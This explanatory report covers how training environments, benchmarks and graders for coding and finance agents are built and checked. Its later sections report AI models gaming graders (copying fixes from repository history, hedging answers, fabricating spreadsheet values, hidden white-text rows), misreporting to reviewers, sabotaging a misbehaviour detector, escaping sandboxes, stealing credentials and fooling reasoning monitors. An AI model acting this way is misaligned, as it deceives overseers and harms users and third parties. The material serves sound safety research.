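Users' reactions are still an imperfect measure of quality. A programmer may keep an edit because its bug hasn't surfaced yet, and Composer at one point learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions. Feedback also becomes rarer as agents take on longer jobs, since it may come only from a user who returns after several hours, though that user can then judge a finished result. Training on these reactions doesn't replace environments. Composer 2 was trained with reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, on tasks chosen to match the product's most common uses.

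Access to users can partly make up for a smaller budget. Kourabi and Patel say this access let Cursor and its competitor Windsurf train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. Composer 2 also started from a strong open model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor later gained more computing power by joining SpaceX. In July 2026, SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, its first model trained with Cursor's help. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and the editor is now called Grok Build.

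### Where coding agents stand

By July 2026, the strongest agents scored above 70% on CursorBench 3.1, which tests the kind of vague, multi-file work that Cursor's engineers give them. In Cursor's results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.9%, at an average cost of $18.02 per task, while Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% at $0.55. Newer models have appeared since. In outside tests reported in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 took an average of 6.7 minutes per task, compared with 17.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. When DeepSeek asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, 52% said yes and another 39% leaned towards yes, though they also mentioned trivial mistakes and misread instructions.

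Older public benchmarks no longer measure this progress well. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after it found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference fixes from memory. Its scores can also miss large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on it, close to GPT-5's 74.9%, but solved only 13% of the 30 tasks from DeepSeek's engineers, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70%. Each of those tasks is worth more than three percentage points, so the set can show a gap this wide but can't separate models that perform similarly.

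The best evidence that training tasks improve coding agents comes from scores measured during a single run. As Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6-Pro with reinforcement learning, its score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and a smaller version's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7. The underlying model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the training. However, training the larger model cost about $2.6 million in computation and also relied on tasks from other fields and an elaborate grader. The run doesn't show how much the model would have improved with fewer or worse tasks.

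Reinforcement learning can also help a model solve new problems, as well as make it more reliable on those it could already solve occasionally. During Composer 2's training, both its average score and its chance of solving a problem at least once in several tries rose. But the outcome also depended on what the model had learned beforehand. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave copies of one model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards. Part of the improvement therefore comes from ordinary code that programmers wrote for purposes other than training AI.

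Some of a coding agent's performance comes from the computation it uses per task rather than from training data. Claude Fable 5 scores 64.2% on CursorBench at its lowest effort setting and 72.9% at its highest.

When one model is trained to imitate another, much of its improvement comes from the model it imitates. Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored about 73% on SWE-bench Verified, and raised the smaller model's score from 22% to 64%. Their tasks made it possible to transfer DeepSeek-V3.2's skill to a smaller model, which is different from improving the best models.

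The contribution of hired engineers is the hardest to isolate. Xiaomi combines its employees' requests, vendors' tasks and GitHub tasks in the same run, so its results can't show how much the expert-made tasks added. Open-source programmers did much of the expert work behind the GitHub tasks, having already written the fixes and, in many cases, the tests.

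## Building environments for finance agents

The spreadsheets, drafts and emails behind a merger stay private, unlike the code that programmers publish on GitHub. An AI developer that wants to train a model on deals therefore usually has to pay someone to create fictional ones.

The finished work is also harder to grade. It may be a memo, a slide deck or a spreadsheet with thousands of linked cells, and none of these comes with tests. Two bankers can value the same company differently, both for good reasons. One might use the average price of similar companies and the other the median. The facts they need are often scattered across files and messages.

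### Project Mercury

OpenAI's best-known attempt to collect this kind of work is a confidential project code-named Mercury. In *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, El Chmouri (2025) reported for Bloomberg that the project employed more than 100 former investment bankers from firms such as JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. Some current MBA students from Harvard and MIT also took part. Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then took a test on financial statements and another on building financial models.

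Contractors earned $150 an hour and were supposed to submit one financial model a week. They wrote a prompt requesting the model in simple terms, then built it in Excel. The models covered transactions such as initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, and restructurings, in which a struggling company typically renegotiates its debts. The workbooks had to follow the industry's formatting conventions, including those for margins and italicized percentages. A reviewer then gave feedback, and the contractor fixed any problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

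A prompt paired with a finished workbook can serve as a demonstration, and a grader could also use the workbook as a reference answer. OpenAI's spokesperson told Bloomberg that experts help to "improve and evaluate" its models, which could cover both uses. The spokesperson also said that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay the experts. If the prompt supplies all the inputs, a model trained on such pairs may learn to build a valuation without learning to find the right numbers in a crowded folder.

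OpenAI has since reported in *Introducing GPT-5.4* that the model averaged 87.3% on an internal test of spreadsheet modelling that a junior banker might do, compared with 68.4% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI says it put particular effort into spreadsheets, presentations and documents for this model. This compares two complete models, so it doesn't show how much the bankers' work contributed.

In July 2026 OpenAI advertised for an in-house investment banking expert, at about $200,000, to help find valuable uses of AI in finance, according to Hale's *OpenAI is looking to hire a investment banking expert* (2026). On 10 September it launched ChatGPT for Financial Services, developed with Morgan Stanley and Evercore, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Targets Work of Wall Street Junior Bankers* (2026) reports. The product can research companies, analyse financial data and build presentations. It also connects GPT-6 Astra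 to data from firms such as PitchBook and Crunchbase, according to Lucy's *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* (2026).

### How professionals build a fictional project

An agent needs a whole world of files to practise finding information as well as using it. The tanker case that Mercor's Brendan Foody presented in the Sequoia Capital talk shows how professionals build one. It is a legal example, but a banker could follow the same steps.

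Lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins wrote the scenario and outlined its data room, the documents that people working on the project would consult. Foody says experts should write these outlines because they know what a realistic project contains. Writing the outline also lets them decide where to put each fact the agent will need.

Using models to help with the documents saves time, but someone has to make sure that the documents contradict each other only where the expert intended. For example, a model writing a routine email might make up a cargo date that conflicts with the contract. An agent might then reasonably rely on the email and give an answer that is wrong under the rubric.

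Once the documents were in Mercor's copies of Google's office programs, the experts wrote prompts and rubrics. In one prompt, they asked for the tanker company's maximum liability compared with Cooper Jefferies Energy Corporation. Mercor then usually has a model attempt a task ten times, and uses automated checks and human reviewers to see whether the scores reflect the quality of the attempts.

A banker writing a task about the sale of a fictional manufacturer might put two versions of a valuation in the data room, and a letter from the lender giving the latest debt figure. The prompt would ask for the share price without mentioning the letter.

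The tanker case comes from APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark for investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of professionals acted out each project for five to ten days. They took roles such as partner or analyst, with one playing the customer. They emailed each other, did research and revised spreadsheets, reports and slide decks, leaving a record of the project for agents to search. *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026) adds that the teams worked in Google Workspace and that Box, a file-storage company, advised on what real companies' file systems look like.

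According to the paper, the professionals produced their deliverables from scratch, but Foody said in a talk that models played a large part in filling the data rooms. Both can be true if the experts wrote the main documents and models added the rest. How the work was divided matters because a team of bankers spending a week on one project costs far more than a banker checking a model's drafts.

### One banking task from start to finish

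Of the 33 APEX-Agents worlds, 10 are about investment banking, 11 about consulting and 12 about law. They contain 166 files each on average, and most of the companies in them are fictional. Every world has nine applications, including mail, chat, spreadsheets and a tool for running code. Two of the banking worlds also have company filings and market data. Agents can't search the web, which keeps the tests repeatable.

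Much of the material in a world has nothing to do with the task. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an assessment for Epoch AI, describes a task about a company that might become a real estate investment trust, a type of property company that pays most of its income to shareholders. The agent has to calculate the present value of those payments, but its folders also hold files about unrelated companies and projects. Brand and Burnham say the clutter is deliberate but can't say how realistic it is.

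Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* (2026) gives a full example of a banking task. The agent starts with a spreadsheet model of a merger between BBDC and TVPG. It has to work out whether each company's shareholders would gain (accretion) or lose (dilution) from the deal.

A common way to measure this is by earnings per share. Suppose a bidder earns $100 million a year and has 50 million shares, so it earns $2.00 a share. It buys a company that earns $30 million by issuing 12 million new shares. The combined company earns

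$$\frac{100+30}{50+12} = \$2.10$$

a share, an accretion of 4.8%. If the seller insists on a higher price and the bidder has to issue 16 million shares, earnings fall to $1.97 a share, a dilution of 1.5%. Bankers therefore make a sensitivity table, which shows how the result changes with the terms of the deal.

The agent must produce two such tables, one for each company's shareholders. Each must cover premiums of 10% and 20% over the current share price, with 10% and 15% of the price paid in cash. The agent must also change two assumptions, raising the savings expected from the merger by 480 basis points (4.8 percentage points) and reducing the expected fall in the bidder's share price by 210 basis points. It must give every result as a percentage with two decimal places.

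The rubric has eight criteria, one for each cell in two four-cell tables. One criterion requires an answer of 36.83% for BBDC's accretion or dilution at a 10% premium and 15% cash. The agent completes the task only if all eight results are right. They come from the same workbook, so one misread assumption could make them all wrong.

This rubric is long for a banking task. The new banking tasks average about three criteria each, compared with about 20 in the banking part of Mercor's earlier APEX benchmark. Many of the new tasks ask for a single number, such as a price-to-earnings ratio, which the agent can get right only by choosing the correct files and doing every intermediate step correctly. This makes the answer easy to check, but the score doesn't show which step went wrong.

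### How Mercor made and checked the tasks

APEX-Agents has 480 tasks, 160 each for banking, consulting and law. Mercor first surveyed 227 people in these professions about how they spend their time. In total, 256 experts with an average of 12.9 years of experience built the worlds, wrote the tasks and reviewed each other's work. They tested draft tasks on leading agents and made them harder. Brand and Burnham point out that this may have made the tasks less representative of ordinary work.

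For 96 of the tasks, an expert who hadn't helped write or review them did the work from scratch. This took 1.37 hours on average, less than the experts' estimate of 1.70 hours. About 10% of these tasks had a minor problem in the prompt, rubric or accompanying information, and Mercor corrected similar problems in the rest of the set.

Vidgen and colleagues also compared the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with experts on 747 marks. It agreed with them 98.5% of the time, versus 89% for the judges on the earlier benchmark. Mercor achieved this partly by limiting the criteria to short facts that are clearly present or absent. This method works for checking a number in a merger table, but it would be harder to apply to the quality of the accompanying advice.

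### From 24.0% to 68.6% in eight months

In January 2026, Vidgen and colleagues tested eight agents, with eight attempts each at every task. The leaderboard uses Pass@1, the chance that an agent meets every criterion on a single attempt. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 24.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 23.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best score in banking was 27.3%.

The agents were also inconsistent. GPT-5.2 completed 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no agent completed more than 13.4% of them in all eight. Foody and colleagues say many failures came from trouble handling ambiguity, finding the right file or keeping track of information, rather than a lack of ability.

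Scores rose quickly during the year:

| Date in 2026 | Version | Best agent | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Original, 480 tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| February | Original, 480 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% |
| June | Original, 480 tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% |
| September | 1.1, 240 tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |

The February score comes from Brand and Burnham, and the June score from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). The best score on the original tasks doubled in five months. The September result isn't directly comparable because Mercor changed the tasks and scoring. According to Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (2026), Mercor kept 80 tasks per profession, clarified them so that each had one right answer, and stopped rewarding agents that gave several answers. They say the clearer tasks raised scores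 overall.

In the new version, the information that settles an ambiguity is often in an email or an old spreadsheet. An agent might have to look through past work, as a new analyst would, to find out whether the team uses averages or medians. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its attempts, but Kimi K3 only in about 15%. When Kimi K3 did search, its success rate rose by 29.7%, the largest gain of any model. It probably failed many tasks that it could have completed if it had searched more often.

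Consistency has improved too. GPT-6 Astra completed 56.3% of the tasks in all four attempts, more than any other model. In September, Gemini 3.7 Flash led in banking with 71.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.3%. There are only 80 banking tasks, so that gap is less than two tasks.

How an agent organises its work may also affect its score. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) had a team of agents, all running GPT-5.6-Luna, divide up the banking tasks and review each other's results. The team completed 41.25%, compared with Mercor's published score of 35.3% for the model working alone. The difference is about five tasks, with a single attempt at each, so it could be partly luck.

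APEX-Agents is mainly a test, and Mercor forbids training on version 1.1. Mercor also builds similar material for training, including a separate set of 874 tasks in 50 worlds that it supplied for one experiment (Mercor, 2026).

### Building a financial model from nothing

The merger task provides a working model to edit. Mercor says agents still can't reliably build a complex model from scratch, though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells the services of bankers who can. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), from S&P Global and its AI company Kensho, tests this directly with 25 tasks covering five types of financial model, including valuations, mergers and leveraged buyouts. In one, the agent has to analyse a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts. It must find the accounts in public filings, build the whole model in Excel and write an investment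 memo as a slide deck.

The rubrics allow for more than one good answer. Each has 5 to 11 categories with several levels of credit, and mistakes that would take longer to fix lose more points. A workbook fails immediately if it is unusable, for example if it uses the wrong financial year or has only typed-in numbers instead of formulas. This is closer to how a manager would judge a draft than checking eight exact values is, but grading one model took an expert more than two and a half hours.

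Finance experts graded ten of the tasks, each attempted by a human expert and two agents:

| | Average score | Average time | Models needing a complete rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 18.3 hours | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 0.97 hours | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 0.71 hours | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 beat the human expert on three of the ten tasks. On average, though, both agents were much better at collecting information than at building a model that someone else could check and update. They often typed in numbers instead of formulas, and sometimes made up values to make a balance sheet balance. One agent used about 88 hidden rows of white text to imitate a table that Excel can produce with a built-in function.

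The human experts' workbooks functioned well, but some of their forecasts were simplistic, such as keeping a cost at a fixed percentage of sales when the accounts showed a trend. A model trained only to imitate these workbooks would learn those habits too.

Krumdick and colleagues also tried using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. Detailed rubrics raised the correlation between its scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62, but it still overrated the agents' work, giving GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% over all 25 tasks. In training, such a judge could reward workbooks that look complete but contain errors an expert would catch. Experts graded only ten tasks, and stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are more useful for identifying types of mistakes to look for than for measuring what agents can do now.

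Another benchmark, also called *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026), covers investment research. It comes from the start-up Samaya AI, which had former analysts and bankers write 220 questions and 11,543 criteria. Samaya's own system scored highest, at 56.0%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 49.2%. The hardest questions asked agents to search the market for companies that fit a description, and on these the best system met only 33% of the criteria. The search isn't limited to a data room, so an agent can easily miss a relevant company.

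### What these tasks leave out

Mercor's survey shows how much of the job is missing. The 58 financial and investment analysts in it spent 47.2% of their time on core work and 23.5% of that core time on financial modelling, so modelling took up about 11% of their working time ($0.472\times0.235=0.111$). They spent 28.2% of their time on meetings and other communication, which APEX-Agents represents only through the messages in its files.

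Even some core work rarely appears in the tasks. Preparing and giving presentations took 11.9% of the analysts' core time, but only six of the original 480 tasks, across all three professions, require a presentation. Research took 13.6%, but only three of the 160 banking tasks are mainly about researching a market or sector. More than half of the banking tasks are discounted cash flow valuations or sensitivity analyses, which produce exact numbers that are easy to grade.

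The tasks also leave out most of the negotiation over what the work should be. A junior banker might deliver the merger tables, learn that the client is worried about debt, and have to redo them with less cash. El Chmouri describes senior bankers constantly asking for small changes to slide decks, then for changes to those changes. An APEX-Agents task has one prompt and one answer, and the instructions tell the agent that it can't ask for clarification. Brand and Burnham add that the tasks don't account for a company's wider policies, processes or strategy.

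The professionals who built the worlds played clients and colleagues, but the agent can only read what they wrote. Keeping them available to respond during a test would be expensive but possible. Doing so during training would be much harder, because a single step with 32 tasks and 16 attempts at each would require 512 separate conversations. A simulated bank for training agents would therefore need models to play most of its clients and staff, with people writing the roles and checking how the models behave.

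## How tasks and graders go wrong, and how they are checked

An agent may fail a merger task because it picked the wrong file or because the task itself is faulty. The data room may lack a figure the agent needs, the rubric may contain a wrong number, or the spreadsheet tool may have crashed. Such faults are common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken.

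### Impossible tasks, strict graders and loose graders

Some tasks can't be done as written. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one from the mathematics library SymPy. A programmer had fixed three problems with one function in a single change. The tests check all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but still failed the tests. To pass, an agent would have to guess the other two or remember the original change. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled from the software's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't.

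In other tasks, the grader rejects good work. One coding task is based on a bug fix in the code checker Pylint, and its tests load a function by the name the original programmer chose, `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails before any test runs. A finance rubric has the same fault if it accepts only the average price of similar companies when the median would be just as defensible.

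OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 tries, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower because the audit concentrated on hard tasks, but these flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. Three experts had independently reviewed each task before the benchmark's release. A reviewer who has the original fix at hand may not notice that the tests depend on its details.

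A grader can also accept bad work. If the tests cover only part of a requested feature, an incomplete version passes. Engineers reviewed SWE-Bench Pro for OpenAI, and in 9.4% of its tasks they named incomplete test coverage more often than any other problem. AI agents that reviewed the benchmark found it in 4.1% of tasks.

An agent asked to fix an old bug can sometimes copy the fix from later versions of the repository, and the tests don't detect the copying. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Its score fell sharply once Cursor sealed the repository history and restricted internet access.

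### Why APEX-Agents 1.1 penalises hedging

Rubrics can also be too generous. Most criteria in Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark checked only whether the right information appeared in the answer, so an agent could pass by reporting results using both the mean and the median when only one was right. In early July 2026, Bennett and colleagues found that models were raising their scores this way, which they called "scattergunning". They point out that a banker doesn't usually hand in a buyout model with a separate version for each possible choice.

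Some tasks were ambiguous, and giving two answers to them was reasonable, so penalising every hedged answer would have been unfair. Mercor therefore had experts audit the tasks three times, twice to confirm that each had a single answer and once to check that the clues in the files were fair. It also told agents not to hedge and introduced a new judge, which gives no credit for a criterion if the agent offers several answers to it. The researchers labelled 1,407 criteria by hand to develop and test the judge.

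The new judge catches far more hedging, but it wrongly fails answers on 8.0% of the criteria they meet, up from 5.3%. If those errors were independent, a perfect answer to a task with three criteria would pass all three 78% of the time, down from 85%. Mercor accepted the increase because the judge was more accurate overall than the average of three human graders. Some older models lost more than 20% of their score to the penalty, while most of the newest lost nothing.

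### Broken software

Even when the task and the grader are sound, the software the agent uses can fail. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), a guide written with the makers of the open-source training program SkyRL, gives several examples. The researchers tested a model with 35 billion weights on office tasks before training it, and they found the faults by reading records of its attempts. The PowerPoint tool returned nothing, even when an edit had worked. The PDF reader jumbled tables with several columns. Some Python packages were missing, and the agent wasted many turns finding out which were installed.

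The researchers fixed the PowerPoint tool, pointed the agent to a better PDF reader and supplied the missing packages. They also changed the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, so that it reminded the agent to finish when running out of room, let it retry badly formed commands and cut off very long tool outputs. These changes raised the model's mean reward from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training, roughly as much as a full pass through the training tasks would have gained with the old harness. The guide doesn't separate the effect of the repairs from that of the added help.

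The repairs also affect what the model learns. A model trained with the faulty PowerPoint tool might learn to avoid PowerPoint, a habit that would be useless anywhere else. Other faults appear only when many attempts run at once. With more than 800 running, requests to the judge exceeded its provider's limits, and a good attempt that the judge never marks can count as a failure. Mercor recommends a trial run of the whole training set with as many simultaneous attempts as the real run will use.

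### How training produces reward hacking

A grader that is too strict wastes good attempts by rejecting them, while one that is too loose reinforces bad work. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a high score more likely, however the model earned it. Training hard against a grader that accepts bad work therefore naturally leads to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

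Hard tasks are especially vulnerable to copying. Suppose an agent honestly solves a task in 2% of its attempts and copies the published fix in another 1%. A third of its rewarded attempts are then copies, and training reinforces them as strongly as the real solutions. Copies would make up only 4% of its successes if it honestly solved the task in 25% of attempts, and all of them if the task were impossible to solve honestly.

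In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin report that a model the AI developer Poolside was training improved its SWE-Bench Pro score by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. The agent had been finding reference solutions in the repository history. After Poolside removed the history, a review of sample attempts found more hacking.

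Hacking isn't always so easy to see in the scores. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned to do this in environments whose prompts did mention one. It was also adding too many caveats to its answers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

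### Four checks and what they miss

**A second expert solves the task blind.** If someone who hasn't seen the answer can reach it, the task is possible, even if the model has never passed it. Blind solving also exposes missing information, as it did in about a tenth of the APEX-Agents tasks that Mercor checked this way. But it doesn't test whether the grader would accept a wrong answer. Two bankers may also fill a gap in the prompt with the same unwritten convention and never notice the gap. An expert working in ordinary Excel won't discover that the agent's spreadsheet tool is broken.

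**Reviewers read sample rollouts and grade them again.** For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI first used an automated filter to check the prompts, tests and past attempts, and it flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and inspecting the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. In a second review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

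Reviewers need to regrade successes as well as failures. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If at least 27.4% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark.

Reading a sample of an agent's attempts can miss rare behaviour. If the agent cheats in 1% of its attempts, a reviewer who reads 50 has a 60% chance of seeing no cheating. A sample taken before training also can't show habits the model develops later, so Anthropic monitors environments during training. Its automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

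A model's written reasoning can mislead the AI reviewers that read it. In a September 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic tested monitors that read the models' reasoning. The monitors would have missed the most serious case because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Penalising suspicious reasoning during training can make this problem worse. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites evidence that models may then hide their intentions and continue to cheat.

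**The developer deliberately overfits a small set of tasks.** A model that trains repeatedly on a few tasks should soon get better at them. If it doesn't, something is probably wrong with the tasks, the grader or the training system. Mercor used 32 tasks that had produced varied scores, with eight attempts at each in every training step. The model improved much more slowly on tasks graded by comparing files before and after the attempt than on tasks graded from the final answer alone. The tool for extracting file contents was losing information, and once Mercor replaced it, the model could learn those tasks too.

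This test takes few resources and detects faults that make scores meaningless. It doesn't detect a grader that is too lenient, because a model can raise its score very quickly by cheating. It also can't find impossible tasks if, as here, the developer has already excluded tasks on which every attempt gets the same score.

**The vendor looks for contractors who used a model.** A developer that pays for an expert's judgement may get a model's instead, including the mistakes it wanted to correct. Cox reports that some people hired to train OpenAI's models lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the work. One researcher asked Barber and Denain, "how do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?", and counted this among the hardest parts of managing contractors.

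To detect model-written work, a vendor can compare a submission with what leading models write for the same prompt, but an expert who edits a model's draft will leave few traces. Some vendors ask experts to work from model drafts, so it matters more whether the expert checked the draft, which comparing the wording cannot show. A rubric can also be poor even if a person wrote it.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

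In November 2025 Anthropic published a study suggesting that reward hacking can change a model's behavior well beyond the tasks where it learned to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to manipulate rewards, either in the prompt or through extra training on invented documents, such as news articles describing the tricks. They then trained it in real programming environments and tested it in unrelated situations.

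The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to follow safety rules. When someone asked about its goals, it listed hacking Anthropic's servers in its private reasoning, then gave the false reassurance that it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Nobody had trained it to deceive. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour beyond the training tasks "emergent misalignment".

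RLHF made the model behave well in ordinary conversation but not in programming, which could make the problem harder to notice. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, worked much better. The model still cheated, but it showed far less of the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating produced the most. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to associate cheating with deceit and sabotage. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the method as a backstop in training Claude. Rogero cautions that the reasons for its success are poorly understood and that later work has found gaps.

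An attempt to reproduce the study outside Anthropic gave weaker results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most runs. Misbehaviour beyond cheating was inconsistent. One of the worst models, trained on invented documents, misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average, mostly because of a 65% rate on one test that involved framing a colleague. Its rate on every other test was 5.5% or lower.

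In two of the four models in the replication, reading the invented documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning began, which Anthropic hadn't found in its own model. Some of the harm may therefore come from the documents rather than from the cheating itself.

A later Anthropic experiment didn't plant any such knowledge. Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) trained a large model on 80 real environments that the company knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making bioweapons. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. When a test had no obvious grader, the trained model appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no sign that it sabotaged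 research or tried to preserve itself.

This suggests a narrower danger than the 2025 study did: a model that will do almost anything for a high score but seems to have no further aims. Such a model is also hard to detect, because ordinary safety tests often lack a grader whose score the model could try to raise. Every environment in the experiment had known loopholes, so the results probably exaggerate the effect of a normal training run, where fewer environments have them. Anthropic suspects that such environments contributed to its models' real break-ins, but its later investigation found no single root cause.

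### Whether developers should use less reinforcement learning

The 2026 essay *We need to RL less* argues that better graders aren't enough. Developers choose tasks that a model usually fails, and the essay claims that this pressure makes the model lose every concern except the score. It cites Anthropic research that found an internal pattern resembling desperation in models given seemingly impossible tasks and linked that pattern to cheating. The essay proposes training on tasks that the model passes about once in four tries. It also suggests training the largest model only lightly and reserving heavy training for smaller models that specialize in programming.

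As the copying example shows, cheating makes up a smaller share of successes when honest success is common. This is a reason to use easier tasks whether or not models feel anything like desperation. Easier tasks also wouldn't waste much computation. At a 25% pass rate, 16 attempts produce both successes and failures 99% of the time, far more often than at 2%.

The main objection is that harder tasks may teach more. One reader who replied to the essay had asked Claude Fable to explain an obscure feature of a video game. The model got around a download limit, read the game's source code and found the answer. The reader doubted that anyone would give up such persistence. Another reader pointed out that nobody has measured how much ability, and how much misbehaviour, each kind of task adds. In an invented example, easy tasks teach a tenth as much as hard ones but add a hundredth of the misbehaviour.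 A developer could then use ten times as many easy tasks and get the same ability with a tenth of the misbehaviour, though ten times as many environments would be expensive.

Anthropic's experiment gives more support to fixing environments than to cutting back on training. Anthropic's released models also go through reinforcement learning, but in environments the company has checked more carefully, and none misbehaved as badly in the same simulations. But the experiment didn't vary task difficulty, so easier tasks might still help.

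### Whether newer models cheat less

Barber and Denain wrote in January 2026 that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. Some later measurements support this. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. In a simulation based on one of the real break-ins, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before acting, both newer models said they believed the setting was simulated, so their behaviour in a real one is uncertain.

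Across developers, the trend is less clear. Rogero found one benchmark on which more capable models cheated less, and two studies in which they generally cheated more, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. Some models that behave well on standard tasks cheat on harder versions, so cheating on a fixed test may fall partly because the test has become easy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on a set of software tasks run by the evaluation group METR, which concluded that the results weren't a robust measure of the model's abilities.

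## How experts are recruited, managed and paid

Experts who write tasks and rubrics often don't know whose model they are training. Developers order the work from data vendors, which recruit the experts. If the experts find out who the client is, their contracts forbid them to tell anyone, even colleagues.

### Vendors and their customers

Most large vendors started in another business. Mercor and Turing matched companies with programmers, Handshake ran a job site for students, and Scale AI organised image labelling for self-driving cars. Surge AI grew by supplying better-paid raters for chatbots. All of them now sell experts' work at a markup. Mercor's was reportedly about 35% in February 2024, according to Contrary Research, a publisher of company profiles.

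In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 specialist firms that build environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. The larger vendors have begun buying them. Mercor acquired Sepal AI in February 2026 and then Deeptune, a start-up that Mercor's chief executive had backed, as Dina (2026) reported in July in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

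Even the big vendors depend on a handful of buyers. Appen, an older vendor, got 80% of its revenue from five technology companies, and *Feeding the machine* reports that its market value fell by 97% from its 2020 level as the market changed. Mercor is looking for other customers. The company announced $750 million in new funding at a $20 billion valuation in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), and said it now also serves large companies outside AI. It plans to open an office in Asia and wants Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

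### Meta's stake in Scale

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's superintelligence lab. This worried Scale's other customers because a developer's orders show which skills its models lack and how it intends to teach them. OpenAI and Google cut ties with Scale, according to Contrary Research, and Handshake's chief executive says demand tripled overnight. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $75 million in February to $450 million in October, although it was already growing very fast before the deal.

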